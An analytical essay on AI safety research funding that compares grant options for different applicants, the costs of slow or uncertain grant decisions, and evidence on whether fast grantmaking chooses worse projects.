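Suppose a student needs $3,000 of computing power to finish an experiment. A BlueDot Rapid Grant is about the right size, and the student's university doesn't have to be involved. The 851 grants in BlueDot's public list on 1 November averaged about $2,500. Most alternatives are far too big. The Cooperative AI Foundation wouldn't process requests below £10,000, and the Alignment Project started at £50,000 and wouldn't have let most students lead a project.

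If the student lives in India or China, BlueDot can't pay. Computing credits might still be possible, since they don't require sending money across a border. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers people doing safety research on open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for adapting models. The company may have its own country restrictions, and the credits don't help with experiments on another company's closed model.

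An independent researcher who needs $40,000 has the widest choice of the four. The Transformative AI Fund, GTR, Lightcone Commons and Manifund's regrantors all consider individuals without an employer, and so does BlueDot if the person is moving into the field full-time. The grantmaking.ai round gave grants of about this size. Its reviewer Gavin Leech recommended a project on Manifund from someone who wanted to move into AI safety permanently and planned to check whether the statistics used in safety tests were making dangerous models look safe.

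This researcher's main obstacle is showing that they can do the work. They have no employer to vouch for them, and several of these funders rely on a small team or a single person who may never have heard of them. A finished piece of work that a reviewer can check in half an hour would probably help more than a longer proposal. They can apply to Mercor's fund only if an institution takes them on.

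For a new professor who needs $600,000, the best options were calls for proposals, and most of them have closed. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* is for academic and nonprofit researchers, but none of the foundation's AI safety calls is open. Coefficient Giving hasn't reopened its technical call. The Alignment Project paid up to £1 million and was willing to delay the start date for new faculty who were still hiring, but it would have ended the agreement if the professor had moved to another university. It is unlikely to run again this year.

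That leaves AI Forge's next cycle, if the professor works in the US, has the right immigration status and can get the university's single place. Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also accept universities, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant this year was close to $600,000. But the professor would be competing with organisations that the recommenders may know much better, and the grants office might object to the overhead cap. On a $600,000 project, a 10% cap would leave the university in our earlier example $270,000 short.

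Academics do win grants when suitable calls exist. The 11 grantees that the Frontier Model Forum announced included the California Institute of Technology as well as the nonprofit Apollo Research. They received an average of at least $450,000 each, close to what our professor needs.

A new organisation's request for $1 million fits well within the first level of Project Tailwind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons are also realistic options. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, makes seed grants of up to $3 million to nonprofits, but founders can approach it only by email. The Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000, and Manifund's largest grants this year were $500,000, so the founders would have to combine a grant from either with other money. They can start before registering a charity if a fiscal sponsor will receive the grant for them.

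The founders are also the only ones of our four applicants who could easily attract the larger funders that have no application form, though they would have to get noticed first. BlueDot's Seed Grants, which go up to $200,000, are one way in for people those funders don't know, because BlueDot also introduces recipients to Coefficient and Longview.

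## What does waiting for a decision cost?

An independent researcher who has applied for $40,000 needs savings to cover rent and other living expenses while the funder decides. The wait also delays the work. In the meantime, the researcher may take another job or a PhD place, and newer AI models may make the research out of date.

The simplest effect of waiting is a late start. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had emailed the fund twice over four months and got no reply. The fund apologised. Approval doesn't always end the wait. One Lightspeed applicant heard within a week but still didn't have the money two months later.

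Losing the person altogether is usually worse than delaying their work. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. Those options have their own deadlines. For example, many American universities require an answer to PhD offers by 15 April. Many newcomers face this choice. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that within five months of the programme, 33% of participants were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found work.

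Some people leave AI safety for reasons other than slow funding decisions. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is by a researcher who gave up after four years of trying to enter the field. They had budgeted $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without income. They left because two funders had rejected them, and quicker rejections wouldn't have helped.

*Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*, a Manifund request from someone in Buenos Aires, illustrates the need for savings. The applicant had paid for their own AI safety studies since a contract at CERN ended in December 2024. They had sent a proposal to Open Philanthropy's technical call a few months before posting the request, and received encouragement only a couple of weeks before posting. If that was the first reply, Open Philanthropy had missed its two-week target.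 The applicant lived on $1,500 a month and asked for two months' expenses plus $1,000 for emergencies. If the money ran low, they planned to interview for jobs outside AI safety.

No applicant seems to have publicly described a newer model making their project obsolete, but when the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's grants, it warned that methods that work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow".

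### When an answer is overdue

JJ Hepburn, who ran the charity AI Safety Support, argues that certainty matters more than speed. In Hepburn's example, an applicant who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. The second applicant waits 50 days longer, but can take a short contract or sublet a flat in the meantime. The first has made plans for day 30, and on day 31 doesn't know whether the answer will come the next day or in two months.

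Hepburn thinks that publishing an average makes this worse, because applicants who have waited slightly longer than average can't tell whether their application is late. Suppose a fund answers 60% of applicants on day 20, 30% on day 60 and 10% on day 150. The average wait is 45 days, but it tells people less and less as time passes:

| Still waiting after | Share of applicants | Average further wait |
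|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100% | 45 days |
| Day 20 | 40% | 62.5 days |
| Day 60 | 10% | 90 days |

At this fund, the longer someone has already waited, the longer they should expect to keep waiting.

EA Funds' own figures on waiting times left out the slowest cases. In the discussion under *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, an applicant's complaint about a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), EA Funds reported a mean wait of 25 days and a median of 20 for people who had applied in the previous 90 days. Others in the discussion had waited three or four months, longer than anyone in that group could have waited yet.

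One commenter asked EA Funds to count only people who had applied at least three months earlier, state how many were still waiting, and publish the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles of waiting time. For our invented fund, those would be 20, 20, 60 and 150 days. Applicants could then see that a few people wait five months, and could save money or look for other work in case they do too.

EA Funds agreed that a few very slow applications made the experience much worse. It also reported an average satisfaction score of 4.58 out of 5 for processing time, and guessed that slowness explained at most 5% of withdrawals. Both figures could miss people who gave up without filling in a feedback form or formally withdrawing.

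The applicant who made the complaint wanted to provide mental health support. They had expected an answer within a month, stopped taking on new work, and were still waiting almost five months after applying. EA Funds disputed parts of this account. It said that its timelines were aims, not promises, and that it had rejected the original proposal while it explored a different version. Some readers thought the applicant should have kept working until the money was certain. One suggested that applicants propose a start date some months after approval, as academics often do. This would protect their existing work, though the new project would start later.

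Hepburn proposes fixed rounds with a decision date that is "embarrassingly achievable". One grantmaker objected that some of the most valuable grants need very quick answers, and that some applications take much longer to evaluate than others. A fund could address both concerns by promising everyone a late date and answering the easy applications sooner. The main danger is that staff would treat the late date as the normal one.

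### How AI Safety Support closed

AI Safety Support helped people enter the field through coaching, a newsletter and fiscal sponsorship. EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* lists $425,000 of funding by July 2022, with $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds. The Future Fund collapsed that November. AI Safety Support then ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the LTFF, and closed in July 2023.

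In the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn gave both burnout and lack of funds as reasons for the shutdown. A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that a shortage of money had delayed the LTFF's decision. The fund would already have rejected the application if it had been below the normal bar.

A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had been talking to a potential donor who could have paid for a whole year of the organisation's work. The donor hesitated because the LTFF hadn't decided, and assumed that the fund had concerns they didn't know about. A short email explaining the delay might have reassured them, even if the LTFF still couldn't make a decision.

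A late grant wouldn't have saved the organisation. By the time it closed, Hepburn no longer wanted to run it even with full funding, partly because that would have meant applying again about a year later. Hepburn also knew people who had received LTFF money more than once but left their projects after bad experiences as applicants. Hepburn acknowledged hearing from more unhappy people after the closure, so these conversations don't show how common such departures are. Hepburn stayed in the field and moved on to a new project, Ashgro, which provides fiscal sponsorship.

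### What happened to laboratory staff

Much better evidence about delays comes from American biomedical research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the R01, a National Institutes of Health grant that usually lasts four or five years and can support a whole laboratory. They included only grants that the agency eventually renewed. About a fifth of these had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and the median gap among those was 88 days.

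Tham and colleagues linked university payments to tax records from 2005 to 2018. They followed about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with one R01, and 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories with several. They then compared how careers changed after the old grant expired in laboratories with and without a gap. This table shows how much a gap raised the chance of having no recorded earnings in the US over the next five years:

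| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| One R01, all staff | +3.0 percentage points |
| One R01, postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 points |
| One R01, faculty | +0.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Several R01s, all staff | −0.9 points, not statistically significant |

The average interrupted laboratory with one R01 had about 8.5 staff, so roughly one extra person stopped working in the US for every four interruptions. About half of these people appear to have left the country, and most published less afterwards. Among those who kept working in the US, staff from interrupted laboratories earned 20% less than their peers.

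Gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues think universities and lead researchers can't bridge even a short gap. An earlier study, *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020), found that laboratories whose funding was interrupted cut their spending by more than 90% at the lowest point. One lead researcher told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had moved to another job by the time the money arrived.

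The funding gaps did not occur at random, and poorly organised laboratories might have lost staff anyway. But careers in the two groups had followed similar paths before the gap, and the results held when Tham and colleagues accounted for how many times each laboratory had resubmitted its application. Laboratories with other R01s showed no effect, which also supports their explanation.

An AI safety researcher living on one grant is in a similar position to a postdoc in a laboratory with one R01, but without a university that might offer teaching work or a small bridging grant. They may also find it easier to get a well-paid job elsewhere, which would make leaving more tempting. But someone who leaves the US can often continue AI safety work from another country, so the 6.1 points aren't an estimate of how many would leave the field.

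The study also measures gaps in funding, which are different from slow decisions. The R01 holders usually started applying about a year before their money ran out, so they could wait many months without a gap. To apply that early, someone on a one-year AI safety grant would have to seek the next one before they had any results to show. Because the study measures gaps, its findings apply best to grantees seeking a renewal, and less well to first-time applicants who still have a job.

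### What Fast Grants recipients would have done

The Fast Grants organisers asked recipients how its quick COVID-19 funding had affected their work. According to the organisers' essay for a16z, 32% said the money had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. The organisers doubted the second figure, because most of these scientists might eventually have found other money. They guessed that the scheme had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months.

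They also asked how recipients would use their existing funding if they could spend it freely. Of those who answered, 78% said they would change their research "a lot", 81% would become more ambitious, 62% would work outside their usual field and 44% would test more ideas that others consider unlikely.

The 78% figure is about restrictions on spending, so it doesn't measure the cost of waiting. A funder could decide in two days and still impose narrow conditions. The survey covered only 81 people, all of whom had received quick, flexible money and had reason to like it. Most of them ran laboratories, and many were at leading universities. AI safety grantees may already have more freedom, since many applicants to open funds choose their own topics. The survey does support the modest conclusion that even well-established scientists can lose months when a new problem appears and their existing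 money is committed to something else.

### Ninety certain days or 45 uncertain ones

We can use the invented fund to test Hepburn's argument. An independent researcher who spends $5,000 a month can apply either to a fund that always answers on day 90 or to the uncertain one, where the average wait is 45 days. We assume that:

- both funds will say yes and pay on the day they decide
- the researcher does no research while waiting, and each month of research is worth $5,000
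- they have $15,000 in savings, enough for exactly 90 days
- nobody with a known date leaves the field because of the wait
- half of those who run out of savings without an answer leave for good.

At the uncertain fund, 10% are still waiting when their savings run out, so 5% leave. The cost in lost research is:

**months of waiting × $5,000 + chance of leaving × value of the research they would have done after the decision**

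The certain wait costs 3 × $5,000, or $15,000. The uncertain one costs $7,500 plus whatever the field loses when people leave. This table shows the total cost of the uncertain wait, depending on how likely the researcher is to leave and how long they would otherwise have stayed:

| Chance of leaving | Would have stayed 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
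| 2.5% | $9,000 | $11,250 | $15,000 |
| 5% | $10,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| 10% | $13,500 | $22,500 | $37,500 |

With our assumed 5% chance of leaving, the uncertain wait is better if the researcher would otherwise have stayed less than two and a half years, and worse if longer. Which wait is worse depends on the chance of leaving and how long the researcher would have stayed. It doesn't depend on the $5,000, which multiplies every part of the cost.

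If uncertainty had the same 6.1% effect that a funding gap had on postdocs and graduate students, the uncertain wait would be worse for anyone who would otherwise have stayed more than about two years. With the 3% effect for all staff, the threshold would be just over four years.

Savings determine who runs out of money before a decision. With $25,000, the researcher could outlast even the 150-day wait, and the uncertain fund would be clearly better. With $5,000, 40% of applicants to the uncertain fund would run out before hearing. The certain wait would also be longer than their savings could cover, but applicants would know from the first day that they needed two months of paid work.

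The table probably overstates the loss to the field, since the fund can give the money to someone else. If the replacement's research were worth 80% as much, the field would lose the equivalent of only one year of the first researcher's work instead of five. The uncertain fund would then be better again at a 5% chance of leaving. Hepburn's argument is therefore strongest for people who have little money and are hard to replace.

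The uncertain fund would do even better if it answered the slowest tenth of its applications by day 90. The average wait would fall to 39 days and nobody would run out of savings, so the cost would drop to $6,500.

### Does delay cost more in AI?

AI companies release new models faster than many funders decide on applications. *Public-facing health information on achalasia generated by large language models*, a comparison of chatbots on a medical topic, lists new models that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI released between 19 February and 1 May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* dates the public launch of GPT-5.6 to 9 July, 77 days after GPT-5.5.

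The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round closed the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the fund published its recommendations 83 days after the release of GPT-5.6. If a team had applied at the deadline to test OpenAI's newest model, that model would have been two releases behind by the time the team heard the result.

But most published research is much further behind than that, for reasons other than slow grants. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate language models, found that the median paper used models that were already behind the best public model when the researchers tested them. Researchers may have chosen older models because they were cheaper or easier to use.

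Publication adds to the lag. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 records and found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) puts the average lag at about 18 months (6.08 quarters) by mid-2026. Cutting a grant decision from 90 days to 45 would shorten an 18-month lag by about 8%. AI safety researchers may publish faster, in which case the grant decision would account for more of their total delay.

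A result from an older model isn't necessarily useless, either. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* notes that a 500-day-old study can still be the best evidence about what it measured. Some results are also cheap to update. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* estimates that a capable undergraduate could repeat selected experiments on a new model for $0 to $5,000 per paper. Old code can be hard to run, according to the same post, but updating an experiment would often still cost less than one month of our researcher's time.

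Delay is most damaging when the work has to happen by a particular date. Testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A grant that arrives after the test period is too late for that model, though the team could use the money to test the next one if it could keep its staff together.

Delay matters least for theoretical work, because a proof or a way of framing a problem can remain useful through many model releases. For a theorist with savings, a three-month wait mostly means getting the result three months later. *Understanding Trust project update*, for example, introduces recordings of meetings about a theoretical research agenda. The researcher made them in spring 2025 and published them only with this update, but still recommended them as a detailed account of their thinking at the time.

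A broader argument against delay applies even to theory. Nan Ransohoff, whose forecast of new AI philanthropy EA Funds cited when it launched the Transformative AI Fund, argues that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately for whether the field grows large enough in time. If so, a 90-day wait would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that period, which would make delay unusually harmful across AI safety. But the argument depends on a forecast, and EA Funds used it while raising money.

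Established organisations with reserves can usually wait for a decision without losing staff. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, announced more than $30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. If one funder took an extra two months to decide on a renewal, FAR.AI could probably keep paying its researchers from other grants, as laboratories with several R01s did.

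An organisation with several funders can still struggle to cover its general costs if their money is only for particular projects. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and helps newcomers publish research, had many sources of project funding but relied mostly on three funders for its general costs. When it had to raise money from the public at short notice in 2025, it blamed the rush largely on slow replies from funders. It also admitted that it had expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep growing.

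## Do quick decisions pick worse projects?

A slower decision can be worth the wait if the funder uses the time to choose better projects. To test whether extra time helps, a funder could decide half its applications in a week and the other half in three months, then compare the research years later. No AI safety funder seems to have tried this. The existing evidence comes from the grants that funders are proudest of, one fund's re-examination of its own early grants, and studies of peer review in other fields.

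### What a slower decision can catch

A funder with more time can compare applications, send them to specialists, and check an applicant's claims with former colleagues. It can also deal with conflicts of interest. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have begun rounds by voting on each conflict they declared. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but has to stay out of the discussion and can't fund the project. A regrantor who decides alone can't hold such a vote.

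A second reader may also notice that a project could do harm. According to one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some managers looked harmful to others, especially to more experienced managers. Platforms with many independent grantmakers are more likely to fund harmful projects, because only one grantmaker has to misjudge a project for it to get money. If each of 13 regrantors independently had a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful project, it would have a 49% chance of being funded.

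### Why fast funders accept mistakes

Fast funders reply that a mistake on a small grant loses little money. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund, which supports work on reducing risks from AI, to a venture capital firm that backs many startups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. The fund also values what it learns from unusual grants. Its team, then working at the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted that such work was useful.

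A small first grant can also postpone the hard decision until there is some work to judge. If a larger funder then supports the project, that is some evidence that the first funder chose well, although the second decision isn't independent of the first. FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, describes a study led by Vincent Traag of more than 109,000 applications to six funders. Researchers who won early-career funding were substantially more likely to win later grants. Earlier studies found the same among applicants close to the funding line, where winners and losers should be about equally good.

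Manifund thinks that public comments from two of its regrantors probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### The grants Manifund is proudest of

Timaeus is also Manifund's main evidence that regranting works. It began as a six-month project on how the inner workings of AI models develop during training. Four regrantors gave it its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving gave $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant.

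Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what an investor would have earned. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, which would make the regrants worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's whole regranting budget up to then ($5.2 million).

The 20% is a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If it were below about 14%, the regrants would be worth less than the $5.2 million. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats everyone who gave in 2023 as part of one funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's later $455,000 therefore earns the same 53-fold return, or about $24 million, so the figure isn't evidence that the quicker money did better. The calculation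 also measures success by what another funder later paid, and Resolution has had little time to produce research.

Speed did let Timaeus start earlier. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the first grant had brought the work forward by months.

Manifund lists five other successes, including a widely used test of hazardous knowledge in AI models and Apollo Research, which Manifund finds less exciting because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere. The six successes cost about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of a programme that bets on rare successes. That's fair if its valuation of Timaeus is right, since no number of harmless failures could cancel out the gain. But donors choosing between funders also need to know what a slower funder would have achieved with the same money and applicants.

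The fullest record is a public dashboard of every regrant. Manifund asked an AI model, Claude, to rank the best regrants, and used its first five choices and its eighth for the list of successes. Manifund doesn't appear to have published a count of failures. Checking what became of 30 regrants picked at random from the dashboard would reveal more about the programme than the six best do.

Slower funders choose their examples in a similar way. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal named seven grantees that stood out, including MATS and Robert Miles. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel's main example was a pair of founders who later raised money at one of the highest valuations in their startup programme.

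### Early grants judged by the full round

Speculation Grants offer a better test, because a group of recommenders later decides how much each applicant should have received. The figures below, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its 2025 equivalent, cover early grants to groups that later received a funding recommendation in that year's round.

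| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early grants | 71 | 82 |
| Total early money | $4.84 million | $7.67 million |
| Early grants larger than the round's recommendation | 7 | 7 |
| Money above the recommendations | $0.85 million (18%) | $0.59 million (8%) |

Most of this early money went where the slower process would have sent it. Speculators did worse with large grants. Over the two years, 8 of the 21 early grants of $200,000 or more exceeded the later recommendation, compared with 6 of the 132 smaller ones. Some of that difference arises because a grant of $10,000, for example, is unlikely to exceed what the round later recommends. One lab at the Australian National University received an early grant of $480,000 in 2024, and the round recommended $32,000. That grant accounts for more than half of the year's total excess over recommendations.

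The Survival and Flourishing Fund had a larger excess, $2.51 million, in the second half of 2023, though that figure also includes one unilateral grant.

These totals leave out the worst cases, because the published list omits groups that received early money but no recommendation in the round. If 95% of the roughly 200 applications in the 2026 round had early money, in line with what the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports for past rounds, that makes about 190. The round recommended only 115 grants, so at least 75 early grants would have gone to groups that got nothing more. Even at $10,000 each, those grants would total $750,000, more than the excess reported for 2025.

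Speculators may have made some of those grants mainly to get the recommenders to look at a project. The recommenders' verdict is also only another opinion about a plan, and some recommenders are Speculators themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could make the test much more useful by publishing the early grants that were valued at zero in its rounds and checking a few years later what each project had achieved.

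### What reviews of COVID-19 funding found

The organisers of Fast Grants judged their scheme largely by asking recipients what they would have done without it. They also pointed to successes such as SalivaDirect, a saliva test developed at Yale University. According to the a16z essay, its developers couldn't get money quickly enough from Yale's School of Public Health. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* reports that some of the scheme's biggest bets had succeeded within a year and a half. Neither account compares the funded projects with the thousands that Fast Grants rejected, or with projects that slower funders chose.

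The Vienna Science and Technology Fund commissioned an outside review of its rapid call, Technopolis Austria's *Evaluation of WWTF COVID-19 Rapid Response Call*. The evaluators spent about seven months in 2023 studying final reports and research collaborations and interviewing applicants and jury members. An outside review is more independent than a funder's own survey, but these methods are better suited to assessing how the projects went than whether a slower jury would have picked better ones.

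A British funding call shows that groups, as well as individuals, can make quick decisions. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* describes a scheme that was open from March to June 2020 and aimed to decide within ten days. Expert panels met every week, considered about 650 applications, and made 52 awards worth around £46 million, an average of nearly £900,000 each. The pace strained staff considerably, and some reviewers became tired and dissatisfied. A funder could probably work like this for a few months in an emergency, but it would be difficult to keep up for years.

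### Do more reviewers choose better?

Reviewers of the same grant proposal often disagree. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) puts the correlation between their scores at 0.2 to 0.4 in many studies, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more stable. If any two reviewers have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers will have this correlation:

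**k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With r at 0.3, the formula gives:

| Reviewers on each panel | Correlation between panels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

The second and third reviewers add far more than the ninth and tenth, but studies differ on how many reviewers to use. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites one study that favoured five and another that favoured 11.

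Even large panels leave a lot to chance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study of 620 funded grants, 59% of which would sometimes have missed out on funding with a different draw of reviewers. Meetings don't reliably help either. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In a larger set of panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across the funding line.

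Agreement matters less than whether reviewers can predict good research. Researchers compared the review rankings of 6,873 grants from the US heart and lung institute with the publications that followed. When one grant led to a highly cited paper and another didn't, the more successful grant had the better ranking only 52% of the time. This test is hard on reviewers because it covers only funded grants, which had all scored well. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) suggests that reviewers can separate good proposals from flawed ones but have more trouble ranking the best. That favours a quick first read followed by a check for serious problems, with less effort spent ranking the proposals that remain.

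The evidence for longer applications is even weaker. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes an Australian trial of simplified review, which used shorter proposals and smaller panels. The simplified panels agreed with the official decisions 72% to 74% of the time and would have cut costs by 34% to 78%. That agreement is only slightly higher than the 68% expected if two panels each picked a fifth of the proposals at random, since both would reject most of them. If the share funded was larger, chance agreement would be lower and the result more impressive. The trial only compared decisions, so it doesn't show which process chose better research.

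Wang's own study is evidence against schemes that rely on one enthusiastic supporter. It used 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang compared two ways the conference could have chosen a few more papers to accept. One was to take those with the best average score, and the other was to take those that one reviewer liked much more than the others did. The papers with the best average scores later ranked, on average, 7.75 percentile points higher in citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09) than those with one enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

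Unlike conference reviewers, regrantors choose which projects to look at, may know the people involved, and spend part of a limited budget on each project they support. Wang also measured citations, which may miss what makes safety research useful, and could verify them for only about 70% of the eligible papers. At the US energy research agency ARPA-E, programme directors can choose projects without a panel. They tend to favour proposals that divide reviewers, and their projects don't perform significantly worse in the short term.

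Still, Wang's result is a reason to ask two or three people instead of one. Fast Grants showed that this can be quick, but it preferred projects that one or two reviewers loved, which is close to the rule that did badly in Wang's test. Manifund's best-known successes also had several backers, with four regrantors supporting Timaeus and three supporting Apollo.

### Grantmakers without a grantmaking background

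The critic who counted four academic-style thinkers for every advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams also checked public staff profiles from five large funders and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a conventional foundation. The critic wasn't neutral, having run an advocacy group that closed after several of these funders turned it down. But they had also spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding, where judges scored applications against written criteria and published the scores.

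The critic also complained that AI safety grantmakers can't easily learn from experience. A malaria charity can check whether fewer people caught malaria, but nobody can count the AI disasters that a policy paper prevented. The critic wanted funders to write down what they were looking for, score applications against it and measure results, and estimated that this would cost half a percent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance.

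In reply, one Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and the critic responded with examples from other foundations. Another grantmaker had come to think that cost-effectiveness was too hard to calculate, so funders mostly had to rely on their best guesses. A third worried that applicants would do things just to score points, such as arranging useless meetings with congressional staff. A reader objected that advocacy could be measured in much more detail than the critic had implied. The critic agreed and suggested counting things like edits to bills.

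Funders also say that suitable people are hard to find. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Scott Alexander recalled asking why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted the jobs. He said the grantmaker Julian Hazell replied that they needed relatively senior people focused on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Another commenter suggested recruiting experienced grantmakers from neighbouring fields and teaching them about AI. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) mentions working on BlueDot's course to train more AI safety grantmakers.

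The critic is right about the missing data, but professional procedures wouldn't necessarily make decisions much more accurate. The heart and lung institute had trained staff and numerical scores, yet its rankings predicted little. Slow reviews can also be informal. Open Philanthropy considered the critic's application for months and then sent a short rejection without scores. Funders could start with an easier improvement, which is to compare their past ratings with results. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers rated applications from −5 to +5, so a researcher could check whether projects with high ratings achieved more than those that barely passed. The fund doesn't seem to have published such a check.

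### When another look pays

A funder should keep reviewing an application only if:

**cost of the review + loss from delay < chance that it changes the decision × amount at stake**

The amount at stake is how much better the right decision is than the wrong one. In this example, a good project is worth exactly what the grant costs and a bad one is worth nothing. An hour of a reviewer's time costs $100, and a month's delay loses 2% of the project's value. The funder is considering one more month of review:

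| | $3,000 grant | $3 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 5 hours, $500 | 200 hours, $20,000 |
| Loss from delay | $60 | $60,000 |
| Total cost | $560 | $80,000 |
| Benefit if 10% of decisions change | $300 | $300,000 |
| Share of decisions that must change to break even | 19% | 2.7% |

The extra month is well worth it for the large grant but not for the small one. The 10% comes from the finding that discussion moved one application in ten across the funding line. It is a high estimate, because some of those changes were probably for the worse. Public funders have sometimes spent far too much on administering small grants. *Community review* cites a Canadian grant system that in 2008 cost more to run than giving every applicant a small grant would have.

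The funder has to apply the rule again to each further month. If a second month of reviewing the $3 million grant would change only 2% of decisions, its benefit would be $60,000, less than the $80,000 it costs. The benefit is also smaller when the choice is close, which is when reviewers are most likely to change their minds. If the money would otherwise go to a project 90% as good, only $300,000 is at stake, and a 10% chance of switching is worth $30,000.

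A harmful project can do damage that far exceeds the size of its grant. If five hours of checking a $3,000 biosecurity project had a 1% chance of preventing $100,000 of damage, the check would be worth $1,000, nearly twice its cost. A fast funder can therefore skip ranking small proposals in detail but should still send the few risky ones to someone who understands the danger.

A funder can also let a large project start before deciding whether to fund the rest of it. Suppose it pays $150,000 of the $3 million immediately, so the team can begin work during the review. This avoids most of the $60,000 loss from delay. The main remaining cost is $20,000 of reviewers' time, which is worth spending if the review changes even 0.7% of decisions.
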